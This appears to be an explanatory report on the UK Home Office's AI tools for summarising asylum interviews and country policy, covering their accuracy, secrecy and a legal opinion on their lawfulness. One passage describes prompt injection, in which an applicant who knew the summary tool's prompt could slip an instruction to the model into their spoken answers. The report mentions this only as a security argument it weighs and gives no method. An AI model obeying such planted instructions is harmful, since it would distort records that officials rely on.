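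Tuckett's inspectors found evidence that staff had used general-purpose assistants, including ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers said they had dealt with these incidents. An AI-generated mistake in a decision therefore may not have come from ACS or APS. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused the claim of a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the WIRED article. WIRED did not establish which tool, if any, had produced the document, so the case can't be counted as a known error by ACS or APS.

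### Calls to stop and promises to evaluate

Before ACS was rolled out nationally, Foxglove asked how the Home Office would deal with the tool's mistakes, address staff doubts and guarantee that the model would not reproduce biases from its training data. The group wanted no rollout until the department had convincing answers. Tim Squirrell, Foxglove's head of strategy, told Computing that people would not trust their lives to a chatbot whose work "has to be thrown out nearly 10 per cent of the time".

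In the pilot, the specialists threw out faulty summaries. In live use, a faulty summary stays in the case unless the dip sample includes it or the decision-maker notices the fault, which makes Foxglove's first question more pressing. Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both tools, commission an independent audit of their accuracy and ask the Chief Inspector to investigate. Illingworth reports that the department has declined to plan an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". The tools can be expected to change at this stage, but this is also when an audit could prevent the most harm.

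The Chief Inspector may still inspect the tools. WIRED reported in October 2026 that the Chief Inspector's office had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing its topics for the following year, according to Bot Mutiny. The office said it was aware of concerns about the tools but could not confirm any topic before publishing its annual priorities. The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors performance and has "already committed to publishing updated evaluations" of the rollout, but gave no date.

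Those evaluations may have to cover a different model. OpenAI told WIRED that it would retire GPT-4 in January 2027. If WIRED is right that the tools run on GPT-4 rather than GPT-4o, the Home Office will soon have to replace the model, and the results from the 203 summaries will apply to a version of ACS no longer in use.

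## What applicants are told and whether the tools are lawful

Applicants could correct some errors in ACS summaries, but the Home Office neither shows them the summary nor tells them it exists. It has also withheld several documents that would help outsiders judge both tools.

### What applicants are told

In a July 2025 freedom of information reply, quoted in Open Rights Group's legal opinion, the department said it had not told interviewees about ACS during the pilot and would not tell applicants after rollout. It reasoned that ACS is an extra aid and that the decision-maker must still review the full transcript. The policy had not changed by August 2026, when, according to Illingworth, Turley wrote that asylum seekers "are not specifically told AI has been used".

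Applicants can obtain the transcript and ask for corrections, but that does not help when ACS produces a faulty summary of an accurate transcript. The woman in the earlier example, whose two detentions were summarised as one, would find nothing wrong with her transcript. She might first learn of the mistake from a refusal letter, and would not learn from it that ACS had made the mistake.

### What the department has withheld

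The Home Office's reasons for withholding information appear in the legal opinion, ministers' answers and Illingworth's article. The table's last column draws on Illingworth and Open Rights Group's October 2026 findings.

| Information | Home Office's reason | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACS prompt | Cyber security and possible abuse of the system | Unpublished |
| Data protection impact assessments | The tools were at an early stage (July 2025) | Disclosed only in redacted form |
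| Equality impact assessments | The tools were at an early stage (July 2025); the department was updating the assessments (April 2026) | Unpublished |
| Whether the tools would join the ATRS repository, and if not, why | Answering this along with other questions would take too much work (December 2025) | Neither tool listed |

The barristers find the security argument for withholding the prompt hard to understand. Disclosure could carry some risk, because applicants' own words make up much of the text that ACS processes. An applicant who knew the prompt could tailor their answers to it or try to slip in an instruction to the model, which the AI Playbook calls prompt injection and lists among the security threats specific to AI. But the applicant would have to do this aloud, in front of an interviewer and often through an interpreter, and the decision-maker is supposed to read the same words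 in the transcript. The risk seems small compared with the value of letting outsiders check what the department has instructed the model to look for.

The "early stage" argument was already weak when the department made it, because APS reached all decision-makers that month. A data protection impact assessment sets out the risks of using people's personal data and how to reduce them, while an equality impact assessment considers the effects on groups such as disabled people or ethnic minorities. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department had completed both assessments for both tools before the pilots. A week later Mike Tapp, a junior Home Office minister, said the department intended to publish updated equality assessments "in due course" once ACS was fully operational. Six months later, it had not published them. Neither minister would commit to publishing the data protection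 assessments. The law does not require publication, although the ICO recommends it.

Open Rights Group also asked in October 2025 for technical specifications, training data sources and staff guidance. It received an answer in February 2026, after complaining to the ICO, but the barristers found little of substance in it. The department said the training data was proprietary information belonging to the organisations that created it. That may well be true of a commercial model, and the Home Office may not know much about the data. But proprietary training data would not explain the lack of information about the department's own staff guidance. Illingworth counts ten freedom of information requests in the group's investigation, five of which the department refused because of the cost of answering.

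Open Rights Group's *New report* (2026), a press release on AI across the immigration system, says officials routinely cite national security when they refuse requests. The table does not list national security as a reason, so this broader complaint should not be taken to describe the dispute over ACS and APS.

### The Information Commissioner's decision

A member of the public complained to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) about one refusal, which concerned details of the pilot evaluation. On 8 June 2026 the ICO upheld the refusal under sections 35(1)(a) and 41(1) of the Freedom of Information Act, which exempt information about policy formulation and information provided in confidence. The Home Office had also cited section 40(2), on personal information, but the ICO based its decision on the other two exemptions.

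The ruling means that the public cannot use this request to get details missing from the evaluation, such as the size of the dip samples, if the request covered them. It does not decide whether the tools are accurate or lawful, or whether applicants should know about them. The ICO also enforces data protection law, so it could still examine ACS under that law.

### The public register

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is supposed to show the public which algorithmic tools government bodies use. It covers tools that significantly influence certain decisions that affect the public, according to the government's guidance *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. According to *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, the government announced in February 2024 that all central departments would have to use the standard.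 The first ACS pilot began three months later.

Illingworth quotes the Home Office as explaining that the entries are missing because development began before the standard became mandatory, and that records "are being completed retrospectively". This could explain a delay, but it does not exempt the Home Office from publishing the records. The government has said that departments will publish records for tools that are live, and APS has been available to every decision-maker since July 2025. Illingworth reports that the schools inspectorate, the prosecution service and the courts service have put their own summarising tools on the register. The Home Office has a single entry, for a tool that sorts visitor visa applications.

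The explanation also suggests the department accepts that ACS and APS belong on the register. Neither tool interacts directly with the public, so the most likely reason for including them is that they influence decisions. That reason is hard to reconcile with treating ACS as too minor an aid to mention to applicants.

### Whether the department followed the AI Playbook

The government published the AI Playbook on 10 February 2025, about two months after the pilots ended. In April 2026 an MP asked whether the Home Office had used it for the asylum tools. Norris replied that the department follows government and Home Office guidance for all AI development, but that the pilots' development and delivery "predated the AI Playbook".

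Norris said that the Playbook did not exist during the pilots and claimed general compliance with guidance. Alsherif and Deen write that the Home Office thereby "confirmed it did not follow" the Playbook's principles, but Norris did not admit that. He also did not say whether anyone had applied the Playbook before the rollouts, which Alsherif and Deen rightly point out came later. The department had about five months to apply it before APS reached all decision-makers, and more than 14 before ACS went live.

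There was also some guidance in place during the pilots. In January 2024 the government had told civil servants to treat generative AI output with caution and to say where they had used it. A framework on generative AI later replaced that guidance and remained in place until the Playbook appeared.

Failing to follow the Playbook would not automatically be unlawful. Public bodies must normally follow their own policies unless they have a good reason not to, but the barristers think it unlikely that this duty covers the Playbook as a whole. They expect judges to use it as a guide to what is reasonable and fair. In its October findings, Open Rights Group blurs the distinction between not following the Playbook and acting unlawfully by saying the opinion concludes that failing to follow the Playbook and other obligations is likely to be unlawful.

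The barristers think the duty would apply if the Home Office issued its own policy on AI in asylum decisions. Norris confirmed in April that APS had no standard operating procedure. Decision-makers therefore have no shared written steps for using it, and applicants cannot hold the department to any.

### How firm the legal opinion is

Robin Allen KC and Dee Masters, of Cloisters chambers, and Joshua Jackson, of Doughty Street Chambers, completed the opinion on 22 February 2026. Open Rights Group commissioned it and published it in March. It explains how campaigners could assess and challenge the government's use of AI, with ACS and APS as its case study. It relies on public information, and no judge has weighed the barristers' arguments against the Home Office's.

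In their legal opinion, the barristers apply the phrase "likely to be unlawful" to one practice, the failure to tell applicants about AI. Most of their other conclusions depend on how decision-makers use the tools or on documents the barristers had not seen. The headline of Open Rights Group's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful* (2026) applies the phrase to the use of AI as a whole. Cloisters, the barristers' chambers, used the weaker "may be" in the headline of *Home Office use of AI in asylum decisions may be unlawful* (2026), and said that aspects of the current use were likely to be unlawful.

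### The right to know and to correct errors

Public bodies must follow a fair procedure, which can include telling people enough about a decision for them to respond before an official makes it. Because a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, the barristers conclude that applicants have a right to know that the department is using AI and how, and to receive the summaries. They consider the argument strongest for ACS, because applicants are well placed to correct its summaries of their own accounts.

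The Home Office could answer that officials do not normally show applicants their working notes, and that a summary adds no new evidence because everything in it should come from the interview. This is persuasive when the summary is accurate, but a faulty summary can attribute something to the applicant that they never said. If the decision-maker holds that statement against them, they will have had no chance to respond to it. A judge would have to decide whether that risk is serious enough to require disclosure in every case. The barristers acknowledge that it "remains to be seen" how courts will apply these long-standing principles to AI.

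Their data protection argument overlaps with this one. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, organisations must handle personal data accurately and transparently. People have the right to know why an organisation is using their data, to get a copy and to have mistakes corrected. The barristers say the department will breach the law if ACS produces inaccurate summaries of personal data, if the department does not tell applicants it will use the tool, or if it does not let them see and correct the output.

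This argument has become stronger since February, because specialists have marked some live summaries as fails and a minister has confirmed that the department does not specifically tell applicants about AI. But a breach is still not certain. The accuracy rule requires reasonable steps to correct errors, so a judge might not treat every faulty summary as a breach. The department could also argue that it only has to explain the purpose of using the data, and that this purpose, deciding the claim, is the same with or without ACS.

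Applicants could in principle request the summary under their right to a copy of their data, though few are likely to ask for a document they don't know about. The law allows exemptions where disclosure would be likely to harm immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how these would apply here.

### Why a human decision doesn't settle the matter

The Home Office replied publicly to the opinion that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that trained officials would make the decisions, according to Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* (2026), a repost of a report by The Independent. This is relevant to one set of rules, the UK GDPR's special controls on significant decisions that are solely automated, meaning that no human is meaningfully involved. Those controls do not apply when decision-makers read the evidence and reach their own conclusions. The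 barristers agree that, on what they know, officials do not appear to have handed their decisions over to the tools.

The other duties also apply to human decisions. An official who decides a claim personally can still overlook evidence, rely on a false fact or follow an unfair procedure. If an official simply approved whatever the summary seemed to suggest, their involvement might not be meaningful, and the special controls could then apply.

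### Overlooked evidence and errors of fact

A decision is unlawful if the official ignores evidence that they had to consider. The barristers argue that it isn't enough for ACS to have processed a relevant fact, because the decision-maker must consider it personally. They see a significant risk that officials will rely on summaries instead of the transcript. But they accept that "no issue would arise" if the decision-maker properly considers all the source material. The department requires this, so their argument on this ground depends on whether the decision-maker complied in each case.

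An applicant could make this argument without the summary. If the refusal letter for the woman in the example never mentioned her three weeks in detention, her lawyer could point to the passage in the transcript and argue that the official had ignored it. The law applies in the same way whether the summary led to the omission or the official missed the page.

A decision can also be unlawful if it rests on a mistake about an important fact and the result is unfair. If the letter said the woman had been detained only once, and the official disbelieved her for that reason, she could rely on this ground. The barristers see a significant risk of such errors, but the pilot figures they rely on give weak support. Specialists removed the faulty ACS summaries before use, and only about two survey respondents lacked confidence in the accuracy of APS. The failure rates from live use, which the barristers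 did not have, support their argument better, though nobody has shown how often a faulty summary led to a faulty decision.

### Inquiries before adopting the tools

The Tameside duty, named after a 1970s case between the education secretary and Tameside council, requires public bodies to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before they decide. The barristers apply it to the decision to adopt ACS and APS. In their view, the Home Office had to measure how often each tool is inaccurate, assess its effect on the quality of decisions, test it for bias and consider alternatives. They say it also had to keep monitoring the tools after rollout.

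They suggest an index to the transcript as one alternative. It could show the decision-maker that, for example, paragraphs 10, 34 and 56 deal with torture. An index could also miss a paragraph, but it would direct the reader to the applicant's own words rather than a rewritten version. For APS, they suggest clearer CPINs with more headings, or an ordinary word search. They found no public evidence that the department had considered any of these options.

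The barristers say the department is at "significant risk" of breaching the duty if it has not made these inquiries. Courts usually give public bodies some freedom to decide how much to investigate, but they examine asylum matters more closely. The Home Office can cite its pilots and, for ACS, the dip sample that began after the barristers wrote. Its position is weaker on APS, because it has published no objective measure of the tool's accuracy and has stopped specialist testing. The barristers add that the department must also take rational account of the results of its inquiries. For ACS, it may have to explain why it considered the live failure rate acceptable.

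### Equality and the ban on torture

Under the Equality Act 2010, public bodies must properly consider how their actions could affect people of different races, sexes, religions and other protected groups. Without the equality assessments, the barristers say they "cannot be satisfied" that the Home Office has done so, but they do not find that it has failed to. Alsherif and Deen go further and argue that the department cannot demonstrate compliance without an assessment. However, Norris says that assessments exist, and the department could produce them in court. A judge would then consider whether they were thorough, including how the department dealt with the pilots' limited testing for differences between groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty by not doing enough to check its facial recognition software for bias.

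Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. It also prevents the UK from sending people to a country where they face a real risk of such treatment, so officials must assess that risk independently and rigorously. The barristers think that leaving the decision to AI would breach Article 3, but that using AI as an aid would not necessarily do so. They think the assessment would probably fall short if the tools created a risk of false or missing information and the department lacked adequate safeguards, "including a robust appeals process". Most refused applicants can currently appeal to a judge, so the strength of this argument may depend partly on how well the planned appeals body works.

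### Court challenges and calls for suspension

Open Rights Group said in March that the opinion opened the way to legal challenges by applicants. No ruling on whether either tool is lawful appears to have followed, and the group's October findings mention no court case. The lack of a ruling is little evidence of how strong the arguments are, because applicants don't know whether ACS summarised their interview, and those who are refused usually appeal to the tribunal. The judge there considers the claim itself and could correct a wrong refusal without examining the tool.

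Sara Alsherif, who runs Open Rights Group's migrants' rights programme, called for an immediate ban in March, without waiting for a ruling. In June, Alsherif and Deen called on the government to suspend both tools, publish the full impact assessments, register the tools and provide remedies for affected applicants. They also want it to consult civil society groups before any future use of AI in the asylum system. The group repeated the call for suspension in October.

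The barristers accept that a tool that makes long transcripts easier to read could improve decisions. They recommend safeguards rather than abandoning AI: clear instructions to read the source material, links from the summary to the transcript, and a record of what the decision-maker opened. The department could also easily meet part of their strongest objection by adding a few sentences about ACS to the information booklet it already produces for applicants. Letting applicants correct the summary before a decision would take more work. Many would need an interpreter or a lawyer to check it, and officials would have to deal with the corrections, which could use up much of the time that ACS saves.
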